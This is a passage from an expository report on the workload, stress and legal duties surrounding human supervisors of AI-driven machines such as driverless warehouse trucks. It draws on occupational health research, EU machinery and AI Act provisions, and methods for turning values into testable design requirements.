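Some of the stress of supervising comes from uncertainty about what the job is. A truck supervisor may not know whether the employer expects them to clear requests quickly or to catch errors that the trucks do not report. They have limited time for both, so if nobody says which takes priority, they have to guess, and may find out only after an accident. Shemtob's *Working Well with AI*, a post that accompanies the editorial, links unclear roles to both undone work and stress, and suggests that employers define which parts of the work belong to the person and which to the AI.

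McLeod (2026), in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, discusses the same gap from the perspective of safety engineering. Ronald McLeod, who has worked on human factors in hazardous industries for more than 40 years, describes learning to use a partly self-driving car, then presents a model of supervisory control and six principal risks. Companies often count an operator's active monitoring as a "barrier", a defence that stops a fault from becoming an accident. McLeod examines that assumption and offers a tool for assessing it.

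Unlike a steel barrier, a supervisor may suffer from being relied on for safety. If the safety plan requires the supervisor to notice every leaning load, the supervisor works every shift under that expectation, whether or not the screen makes it possible to meet. The previous section's rule that responsibility must not exceed ability therefore also helps limit stress.

The best-known theory of how responsibility and control affect health is Robert Karasek's demand-control model. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), Karasek used surveys of American and Swedish workers to argue that heavy demands do most harm when people have little say over how to meet them. He divided jobs into four types:

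| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High-strain job | Active job |
| **Low demands** | Passive job | Low-strain job |

Karasek expected active jobs to help people learn and passive jobs to erode their skills and initiative. A supervisor who oversees 24 trucks but cannot influence the queue or slow the fleet has a high-strain job, which may become passive on a quiet night. If the supervisor had authority to pause some of the trucks when the queue grew, a busy shift would be closer to an active job, even with the same number of requests.

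Karasek's "control" means a worker's freedom to make decisions and use skills, which differs from meaningful human control over a machine. A supervisor may be able to halt any truck but have no say over breaks, methods or the number of trucks they supervise.

Later studies support some parts of the model better than others. In a 1999 review of 20 years of research, Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes found fairly consistent evidence that workers with high demands and low control had worse psychological wellbeing. They found weaker evidence that control cancels out the effect of high demands. An employer therefore can't assume that giving a supervisor more freedom will make up for having too many trucks to supervise.

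The evidence on heart disease is larger. Mika Kivimäki and colleagues, in *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (2012), pooled individual records of 197,473 people from 13 European cohort studies. About 15% reported job strain, meaning high demands combined with low control. Over an average of seven and a half years, 2,358 participants had a first coronary event. The rate was 23% higher among people with job strain (95% confidence interval 10% to 37%).

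The effect is modest, at roughly three extra cases per 1,000 people with job strain over the period, because cases were rare overall. The estimate was also higher in studies that had published their results (43%) than in those that had not (16%), which suggests that earlier published estimates were too high. If the link is causal, eliminating job strain would have prevented about 3.4% of the cases.

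Mathilde Lavigne-Robichaud and colleagues followed about 6,500 white-collar workers in Canada for 18 years. They reported in 2023 that men exposed to either job strain or an imbalance between effort and reward had a 49% higher risk of coronary heart disease. Men exposed to both had about twice the risk of men exposed to neither. The results for women were inconclusive.

Both studies observed people in the jobs they already had, so differences in income, health or habits may explain some of the association. Neither examined people who supervise AI. The studies give employers a reason to avoid jobs that combine high demands with low control, but nobody can use them to calculate how many heart attacks supervising a fleet of trucks will cause.

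### Measuring a supervisor's workload

To keep workload within limits, an employer has to measure it, most commonly by asking workers to rate it. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in 1988. A person rates a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number is bad on every scale.

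In the full version, the person also compares the scales two at a time and says which of each pair contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times a person picks a scale is its weight, *w*, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings, *r*:

workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average. Either way, the total can hide what a designer needs to know. These invented ratings from the warehouse both average 50:

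| Scale | Busy shift | Quiet night |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 10 |
| Performance | 30 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 70 |
| Frustration | 20 | 80 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** |

Fewer trucks would probably help on the busy shift but make the quiet night shift worse. A requirement should therefore set limits on separate scales, or at least make the employer review each scale.

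Ratings have other weaknesses. People usually give them after the task, when they may remember the worst few minutes better than the rest. They may also hesitate to report a high workload if a manager will read their answers. Physiological measures avoid some of these problems because they are recorded during the work. Mental effort tends to widen the pupils and make the intervals between heartbeats more regular, and it changes the brain's electrical activity. But pupil size also changes with light, and climbing stairs, drinking coffee or feeling alarmed also affects the heart.

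These methods often give different answers about who is overloaded, so they do not all measure the same thing. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Gerald Matthews and colleagues had people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle, a job similar to the truck supervisor's. Participants' ratings and several physiological measures each responded when the task became harder, but they were only weakly related to one another. Someone whose heart measurements indicated a high load might report a low one. Performance can differ from both, because a person may keep results steady by trying harder and become fatigued as a result.

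A sensor that detects workload in a laboratory may still give the wrong result when a factory uses it to judge an individual. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory systems that classify load with better than 90% accuracy, but these combine several measures and require body-worn sensors and eye tracking. Pereira and colleagues found that no method of measuring mental load has yet proved reliable across workplaces.

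Conklin and colleagues propose to estimate load from the surroundings instead. Their example is a submarine where one sailor operates the combat system and, in the proposed design, also monitors cyberattacks on nearly a thousand connected devices. The software would infer a high load from data the submarine already records, such as more than 15 nearby vessels or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour, and would then hold back low-value alerts. It would also estimate exposure to attack separately, and show more alerts when the submarine was connected to outside networks.

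A warehouse could make a similar estimate from the number of waiting requests and the number of trucks in shared aisles, without putting a sensor on anyone. But such an estimate describes only the situation, so it cannot detect that a supervisor slept badly. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design on people, and they present the link between surroundings and quality of review as a hypothesis. They also recognise that a system that handles more alerts by itself when people are busy may lead operators to trust it too much, so they would keep a record of every hidden alert and regularly make operators review a sample.

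For now, it is sensible to use several measures and to investigate when they disagree. If supervisors clear requests quickly but report high effort and frustration, good output figures don't show that the job is tolerable.

### What overseers wanted from the job

Designers can use most workload measures to judge how hard a job is, but learn little from them about how to improve it. Faas and colleagues ran exam-marking workshops that are more useful for this. The 12 participants, all experienced in marking their own subject, worked in groups of three. Each group met for two two-hour sessions. After the 20 minutes of checking the AI's marks, they discussed what had gone wrong, then designed a better interface on paper.

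Most participants started by marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They knew their role was to oversee, but the page looked like the exams they used to mark, and they fell back on old habits. This was slower than marking alone would have been, because they also had to compare the marks. Participants reported feeling unsupported, bored, tired or useless. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the task in their free time.

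How people understood their purpose affected how they felt about the work. Two participants in the same group had the same software, time limit and answers to check. One concentrated on answers to which the AI had given full marks, which was efficient, but felt bad about only ever taking points away from students. The other looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group.

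Faas and colleagues organised their findings with the SMART model of work design (stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable), which Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight published in 2024. Faas's team derived 12 considerations for designers from the workshops and the model. The last column below applies them to the warehouse.

| Quality of the work | Considerations | A warehouse version |
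|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful oversight | The supervisor investigates repeated faults as well as clearing requests |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | The screen shows where trucks tend to fail and what came of past interventions |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | The supervisor may postpone a harmless request and choose how to check a load |
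| Relational | Relationships with peers, with people affected, and with the AI | Supervisors discuss odd cases with each other and with staff on the floor |
| Tolerable | Avoiding role overload; avoiding role conflict | The employer limits the queue and says whether speed or checking comes first |

The considerations can conflict. More feedback may help supervisors learn, but it may also add to their workload. Letting people choose their own methods may leave them less sure what their employer wants. Some participants wanted the AI to look or talk like a colleague, which might make the work less lonely but could also make them trust it too readily.

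Industrial designers have to borrow carefully from this study. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it tempted people to mark everything again. Leaving it out works when people can check just a selection, but every stopped truck needs a decision, so the truck supervisor needs a button for each request. The broader lesson, that people infer what their job is from a screen's layout, should still hold. If the biggest thing on the supervisor's screen is a count of waiting requests, the supervisor will probably treat clearing them as the job.

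Faas and colleagues say that marking involved no direct time pressure and few real-time interventions. Participants did have a time limit, but pausing to think would not harm any student. None of them oversaw AI for a living, and nobody tested whether the finished designs reduced stress or caught more errors. The study applies best to product inspection, where operators also check a stream of finished judgements. For grid control and driverless trucks, it offers ideas to test.

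### Requirements for the supervisor's job

An employer can still write requirements that address each cause of strain, as long as it tests them on site and adjusts the thresholds. The figures here are starting points for the warehouse.

When the trucks send few requests, nobody should watch the map for more than 30 minutes without changing to a different kind of work. Watching other trucks on another screen doesn't count. The tester checks the rosters, then stages leaning loads at random times, some early in a supervisor's turn at the map and some late. If supervisors detect clearly fewer of the late ones, the turns are too long.

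Half-hour turns suit the warehouse and product inspection better than a grid control room. The manual operators Bainbridge describes caught up on the state of the process before each shift. A grid operator who had to do this at every changeover would spend much of the day on it. Grid operators could overlap their turns, so that one keeps track of the grid while the other rests.

**Active tasks.** Supervisors should have work that keeps them involved with the trucks during quiet periods, such as inspecting a random sample of loads by camera or driving a truck remotely for a few minutes. Conklin and colleagues' forced reviews have the same purpose. The work should be useful, since people soon recognise a task that exists only to keep them awake. The software should withdraw the work when the queue grows. Extra tasks may tire people as well as engage them, so the tester should compare detection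 and frustration ratings with and without them.

A break has to relieve the supervisor of responsibility as well as let them leave the chair, so either a qualified colleague takes over or the trucks stop. A rule that allows breaks "when the queue is empty" doesn't work if one person supervises all 24 trucks, because the queue is never empty. The tester can compare break times with the request log. A break counts as missed if the supervisor answered a request during it.

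The employer should state in writing which failures the supervisor must look for, which failures other people or safeguards must prevent, and which tasks to leave undone when there is too much to do. To test this, an assessor gives the supervisor and the shift manager the same five situations in separate rooms and asks what the supervisor should do first. If their answers differ, the job description is at fault, and the employer has to correct it before the next shift.

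The employer also needs to check whether the requirements work over months, which no single test can show. The Society of Occupational Medicine (SOM) says organisations that introduce AI should monitor its psychological impact alongside productivity. To do this, the warehouse could collect anonymous workload ratings every month, keep the six scales separate, and review the job after each change to the software, staffing or number of trucks.

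## What the law already requires

In the European Union, reducing a supervisor's fatigue is a legal duty. Three laws matter most to the warehouse: the Machinery Regulation, which binds the company that makes the trucks; the AI Act, which binds both the company that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it; and a 1989 directive that binds every employer. All three contain few numbers, so a company may not know how much fatigue is too much.

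### Fatigue and stress in machine design

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III lists the health and safety requirements for machines. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, and most requirements apply only if the machine presents the hazard they address.

Under point 1.1.6, the manufacturer must eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them to the minimum possible, taking into account a list of ergonomic principles. Two of these directly concern the truck supervisor: avoiding a work rate that the machine determines, and "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

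The 2006 directive already included both principles, but only as examples, after the words "such as". The new list follows the words "at least", so manufacturers must now take every principle on it into account. This requirement is weaker than a ban, so a machine that sets the pace of work is not unlawful for that reason alone. However, its manufacturer needs to be able to explain why the remaining strain is the minimum possible.

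That minimum level of strain falls as technology improves, because a machine that cannot fully meet an objective must come as close to it as the state of the art allows. For example, once one company sells trucks that reliably report their own leaning loads, its rivals will find it harder to justify a fleet that somebody has to watch all night.

The regulation adds duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", which broadly means machines that learn. Their screens and controls must suit the foreseeable users. Where relevant, the machine must also respond appropriately to people's words, gestures and movements, and tell operators in a way they can understand what it is going to do and why. For a cobot that learns, letting the technician see the arm start to move will probably not be enough. A projected outline of the arm's next path could show what the cobot will do, but it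 is harder to show why it will do it.

Point 1.3.7, on moving parts, covers both dangerous contact and psychological stress from interacting with the machine. The manufacturer must adapt its measures against both to how people and machines share the space. For example, a colleague on foot only shares the aisles with the trucks, while the technician works directly with the cobot. A truck that passes someone at a physically safe distance may still frighten them, so the manufacturer has to consider that as well as the risk of collision. The regulation does not specify how close or how fast a truck can pass before it becomes too stressful.

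Point 1.1.6 does not clearly cover the supervisor of a driverless machine. It protects "the operator", meaning someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. The regulation defines a driver as an operator but a supervisor only as "a person", so a manufacturer could argue that the supervisor's desk falls outside point 1.1.6. The argument looks weak, because someone who stops and starts trucks is operating them in the ordinary sense. A buyer can avoid the dispute by specifying in the purchase contract that the supervisor is covered.

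Point 1.6.4 may make the supervisor's job harder. It requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene, and to make any remaining interventions easy and safe. This reduces workload and exposure to danger, but it also removes the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed, and point 1.6.4 does not require manufacturers to replace that practice.

### What the truck supervisor must see and may do

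Driverless trucks count as autonomous mobile machinery, which has its own rules. Point 3.1.1 defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. The supervisor therefore does not have to watch all the time, so the manufacturer cannot design the truck to rely on constant supervision. The truck's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a remote order.

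Point 3.2.4 requires the information from a truck to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning, and to alert them to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that requires them to intervene. The truck with the leaning load sends no alert and appears on the map to be working normally. On a literal reading, the fleet fails point 3.2.4. The manufacturer could reply that a truck can only report what it can detect and that the annex allows for the limits of technology, but this defence would be weak if suitable load sensors were already on sale.

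Under the same point, the function may only let the supervisor stop a truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while the truck's protective devices are operational. A designer could meet the visibility condition by locking the release button until the camera view is open. The lock would prevent a tired supervisor from releasing trucks straight from the list of requests, although the software could not detect whether they had looked at the picture.

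The warehouse supervisor can also drive a truck remotely. While doing so, they are a "driver" under the regulation, and different rules apply. The truck must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if a validation signal does not arrive within a specified time, which the regulation does not set.

Rerouting is harder to classify. Sending a truck around a blocked aisle is more than stopping or starting it, and may not move it to a safe position. A cautious manufacturer could put rerouting in the fleet-planning software instead of the supervisory function.

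The truck must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. The regulation does not explain this rule, but the definition suggests a reason. A supervisor who watches only some of the time depends on alerts, and if the connection fails, a truck with a problem can neither send an alert nor receive a stop command. A tester can cut the connection during a busy shift and check that every truck stops without creating a new danger.

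The function can, however, be active while nobody is at the desk, because point 3.2.4 does not require a person to be present. It also sets no deadline for answering an alert and no limit on the number of trucks per supervisor. A site where one person supervises all 24 trucks and never clears the queue could comply.

The regulation requires autonomous machines to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or to carry sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. Emergency stops may only back up other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the supervisor's stop button alone to deal with the risk of falling loads.

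The regulation also requires machines that learn to record data on the decisions of their safety software and keep it for one year. Logs of interventions and of safety software versions must cover five years. These records would help an investigator trace an accident to earlier decisions, but they exist only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see them.

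### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices outright, including most emotion recognition at work, and places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. It calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer. In the warehouse, these are usually the manufacturer and the employer. (Confusingly, an "operator" in the AI Act is a company such as a provider or deployer, not a person at a machine.)

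The provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which it works. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

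- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but sets no level for either. Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop must take effect or what share of errors an overseer should catch. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak requirement, because an inspector can know about the bias and still have only five seconds for each image. The article sets a firm number only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

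Article 26 covers the employer's duties as the deployer of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think following the instructions may create a serious enough risk, and keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

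The article does not define "support", which could include enough colleagues and enough time, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. It also does not mention the overseer's fatigue or motivation.

### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

An industrial system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the way a company uses it.

The product route covers an AI system if it is a product regulated by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. A component can qualify either because its purpose is to prevent harm, as with software that detects people in front of a truck, or because its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a gas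 heater burn more efficiently. The software is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. Software that plans truck routes to save time might also qualify if a bad route could send a truck into an occupied aisle.

The draft counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. A tedious night shift spent watching a screen would not qualify, so this test protects people better from accidents than from strain.

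The other route is through the act's Annex III, which lists uses such as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Formaldehyde plants are not on the list, so the advisory panel that Abbas and colleagues tested would need to qualify in another way.

Grid control is on the list, but it is hard to tell which systems count. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include a system that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. They exclude a system that predicts outages and warns the control centre, because the operator decides what to do and the warning is only one of several precautions. They also exclude a system that finds anomalies for an operator to check. GridOptions could be included or excluded, since it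 supports decisions about overloaded lines but leaves each decision to the operator.

The European Commission treats the operator's judgement as a reason to exclude a system from the high-risk category, so Article 14, which is meant to make that judgement effective, does not apply. The Commission argues correctly that a false warning causes no outage, but a missed warning may matter a great deal if operators have come to depend on the tool. A company should therefore repeat the classification as working habits change, and certainly if a tool goes from advising staff to acting by itself, as Swissgrid's did in Switzerland.

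Annex III also covers AI used to manage workers. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's summary, lists AI that monitors or evaluates performance, or allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a high-risk system in which a logistics company's software ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and refused shifts, then assigns the best shifts to those at the top. Software that tracks parcels and reports a wrong route only to the employee in charge is not high-risk, because any monitoring of workers is incidental.

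By this reasoning, the warehouse software need not be high-risk if it sends the nearest colleague to free a pallet, but it probably would be if it chose whoever had cleared pallets fastest in the past. The Siemens inspection model scores products, so it would not normally be high-risk under this heading, but it might be if the factory used inspectors' disagreements with the model to rate their performance.

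### What changed in July 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, just before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as grid control and worker management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

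Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a scheduling system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the high-risk rules, unless it significantly changes the design. A private warehouse could therefore buy a new copy in 2029 without having to follow Article 26. The exemption also gives the provider a reason not to redesign the system, even if a new design would be easier to oversee.

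For trucks and cobots, the larger change is that machinery moved from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but through the product's own safety law to those in Section B. The Commission must therefore add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which it can adopt itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Article 14, the act's other technical requirements, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

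Article 26 is not among them. The European Union's instructions to the Commission would therefore not carry over the employer's duty to assign competent overseers with authority and support when the AI is a safety component in a truck. That duty would still apply to worker-management software at the same site if the software is high-risk. A warehouse could therefore have greater duties under the AI Act to the workers its software schedules than to the person supervising its trucks.

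The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplicate assessments. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance to make European companies more competitive. A single assessment can also be better for safety, because a vision system's safety depends on the truck's brakes, speed and load.

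The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) makes the opposing case in Social Europe. It describes a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, training data or AI system was at fault. ETUC objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to AI Act rules such as those on data governance and bias, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. It adds that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. It also worries that lawmakers may further narrow the definition of a safety component.

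ETUC is right about the uncertainty, but moving machinery to Section B does not by itself create two years without protection. The AI Act's rules for AI in products will not apply before August 2028 in any sector, and the delegated act is due to apply by the same date. The postponement delays protection for workers by a year, since the rules would otherwise have started in August 2027. The move to Section B also makes the start date for machinery depend on the Commission. Under Section A, the high-risk rules would have started automatically, but now they will be delayed if the Commission is late. It had not yet adopted the delegated act when EUROGIP published its account on 6 August 2026.

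In the forklift example, emergency braking is meant to prevent injury, so it fits the current definition of a safety component. ETUC's concern is about later changes. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require a record of the system's safety decisions if the system learns. The driver would still have no right to see that record, which supports ETUC's demand that workers' representatives be able to investigate failures.

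### The employer's general duty

Directive 89/391, the EU's framework law on health and safety at work, already applies through national laws and has done so since the early 1990s. It makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. Employers must adapt the work to the individual, including the choice of equipment and working methods, with the aim of "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate" and reducing the effects of such work on health. They must also consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect safety and health.

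This duty fills part of the gap left by Article 26 because it covers the truck supervisor whether or not any AI system counts as high-risk. It also covers decisions that the manufacturer cannot make, such as how many trucks each supervisor oversees and how long each turn at the screen lasts. However, it mentions monotony and pace but sets no limit on either, and it does not address whether a worker can effectively oversee a machine.

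The version of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. A works council could therefore negotiate the half-hour limit that the directive leaves out.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the duty to relieve monotony. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce this general duty, the government must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. A truck carrying an unstable load past a person could meet that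 test, but a supervisor's boredom or anxiety rarely would unless it led to a physical danger.

The 1970 act also applies only to employers, not machine manufacturers. Manufacturers of driverless trucks can follow a voluntary American standard, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, and can face product liability claims after an accident. Some states limit warehouse quotas. Federal law has no rule like the EU's, which bars a truck from running while its supervisory function is off.

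### Where the law gives a number

Lawmakers have fixed how long companies keep records more precisely than how long a person may watch a screen.

| Duty | Who has it | What the law fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce fatigue and stress (Machinery Regulation, 1.1.6) | Manufacturer | Principles to take into account | How much fatigue is too much |
| Provide a supervisory function (3.2.4) | Manufacturer | Permitted commands; no operation when it is off | Trucks per supervisor; time to answer an alert |
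| Record safety data (1.2.1) | Manufacturer | One year for decisions of learning machines; five years for interventions and software versions | Access for workers |
| Make oversight possible (AI Act, Article 14) | Provider | A way to stop in a safe state | Speed of the stop; share of errors caught |
| Staff the oversight (Article 26) | Employer | Logs for at least six months; notice to workers | Enough competence, time and support |
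| Relieve monotony and fixed pace (Directive 89/391) | Employer | Consultation on new technology | Length of turns; pace of work |

As a general rule, European working-time law entitles workers to a break if their day is longer than six hours, 11 hours of rest in every 24, and an average week of no more than 48 hours. These limits address long hours rather than sustained monitoring. A supervisor could watch a screen where little happens for almost six hours before the law required a break, although detection in Mackworth's test had already fallen after half an hour.

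More precise figures usually come from technical standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for a particular law, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that the Machinery Regulation did not yet have harmonised standards for AI. Until it does, machine manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once these exist. ETUC accepts that this provides some continuity but points out that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create a missing one.

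The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, explains how to apply Article 14, although it uses the 2024 text of the act. Following such guidance does not create a presumption of conformity. For now, the manufacturer has to choose the figures for the trucks, and the employer has to choose those for the supervisor's job. Each should be ready to justify its choice to an inspector.

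## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

If an employer limits each of a supervisor's turns at the screen to 30 minutes, an inspector may ask why the limit isn't 20 or 60. A good answer has to explain how the figure relates to the supervisor's health, because the figure has no value of its own.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, describes how to make such a connection in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). His "values hierarchy" has values such as health or autonomy at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Norms tell people what to do or avoid for the sake of a value, and design requirements specify what a norm means for a particular product or workplace. Designers work down the hierarchy to make a value specific, and anyone who doubts a requirement can work back up by asking what it is for.

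One of his examples, which the institute Delft Design for Values (2018) also mentions, is housing for chickens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough space, and the matching requirement is a minimum area per hen. EU law sets this minimum at 750 square centimetres for a hen in a cage and about 1,100 for a hen in a barn, but nobody could deduce either figure from the idea of animal welfare.

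*How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming-technology project IoF2020, also treats the steps as translation rather than deduction. It turns the value of autonomy into a requirement to show users their options with the pros and cons of each, much as GridOptions does for grid operators.

Designers have to defend each step from value to norm to requirement. A norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be enough to respect it. A yearly medical check for supervisors is an appropriate response to the value of health, but it is not enough, because it does not remove the cause of the strain. A requirement should be specific enough to build, and meeting it should count as meeting the norm. Setting out the steps also helps people find where they disagree. A trade union may accept that supervisors need protection from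 overload but reject the employer's figure.

### What the engineering standard adds

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard for this kind of work. ISO and IEC have since adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard adds a process, with roles and records, to van de Poel's idea.

The project team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, including people who never use it. The team then asks these people, or their representatives, about the values at stake, using questions drawn from several ethical theories. Managers agree on priorities. The team then writes "ethical value requirements" and turns these into system requirements. It keeps a register that links each requirement to its value, so an engineer who wants to remove a feature two years later can find out why it is there.

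*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports using several moral theories because each encourages a different view of the same technology. In the warehouse, a question about benefits and harms might bring up the constant queue, one about character might bring up fading skills, and one about duties might bring up who takes the blame for an accident.

The standard does not specify how many trucks a person can supervise, so a company could follow every step, keep an excellent register and still choose a limit that does not protect anyone.

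### Six parts of a requirement

Many ethical guidelines for industry offer only norms. Guillen and Teodoro (2022) apply the European Commission's expert principles to factories in a workshop paper (its printed title, *GConsumers and Audiovisual Platforms*, does not match its subject). They recommend training operators to challenge the AI and assessing its effects on mental health. They also want accuracy to be "particularly high" where a system can directly affect workers. These recommendations are sensible, but a tester could not fail a system on them because they include no figure for accuracy and no method of measuring it. Guillen and Teodoro call the paper a starting point and ask for more specific measures.

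A usable requirement has six parts, and leaving out any one of them causes a predictable problem.

| Part | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | The manufacturer and the employer each expect the other to act |
| Operating condition | The employer applies a result from six trucks to all 24 |
| Measured quantity | People argue about whether a supervisor was "overloaded" |
| Threshold | Any result can pass |
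| Test method | Two testers reach different conclusions about the same shift |
| Action on breach | The site records the same problem every week and changes nothing |

### From "protect supervisors from overload" to a written requirement

The norm "protect supervisors from overload" serves two values, the supervisor's health and control of the trucks. An overloaded supervisor may release trucks without looking. The norm is not enough for either value, because an employer could satisfy it with a night shift on which nothing happens. Underload needs its own norm, and the half-hour limit on watching the map is one way to specify it.

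The employer then has to decide what to measure. Counting trucks is easiest, but the count is a poor measure of workload if some trucks need help twice as often as others. Ratings from the supervisors are closest to what the norm is about, but they usually come too late for anyone to help during a busy hour. A third option is utilisation, the share of working time a supervisor spends handling requests. The fleet software can calculate it throughout the day from the request log, but the limit on utilisation has to leave time for the work supervisors do between requests.

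A limit of 70% would leave 18 minutes free in every hour. The 70% figure is a common rule of thumb from research on other supervisory jobs, including air traffic control, so the warehouse can use it only as a starting point.

The period over which the percentage is measured matters as much as the percentage itself. Requests arrive unevenly, so a supervisor would exceed a limit applied to each five-minute period many times a day without harm. A limit on the weekly average would allow a badly overloaded day if other days were quiet. An hour is a reasonable compromise for deciding when to give the supervisor help, and a whole shift is better for judging whether they have too many trucks.

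The written requirement could be:

> While trucks are running, the site manager must ensure that no supervisor spends more than 70% of their time at the desk in any hour handling requests, as measured from the request log. Before the site changes the software, the screen or the number of trucks per supervisor, at least six supervisors must each stay within this limit in a four-hour simulator trial. Between them, they must refuse to release at least 19 of 20 trucks with visibly damaged pallets. If a supervisor exceeds 70% in any hour at work, a colleague must take over some of their trucks, or those trucks must stop. If a supervisor exceeds 70% over a whole shift, the site manager must give them fewer trucks from the next shift.

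The site manager is responsible because the employer decides on staffing. But the manager depends on the manufacturer for the log and for a way to transfer or stop trucks safely, so the purchase contract needs a matching requirement for the software.

Someone could challenge any of these choices. A supervisor might say that one difficult request is more tiring than five easy ones, and the employer might find that 75% does no harm. Because the requirement is explicit, they can settle the argument with evidence from the site.

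### What workers know that designers miss

*Development and application of a human-centric co-creation design method for AI-enabled systems* (Waschull and Emmanouilidis, University of Groningen, 2022) describes a way to bring more people into these decisions. Waschull and Emmanouilidis tested it in three online workshops for a European research project on AI in manufacturing. The workshops covered quality inspection with robots at Philips, the production of car parts, and mobile robots that predict human behaviour. They had 29, 20 and 18 participants and lasted from two and a half to four and a half hours.

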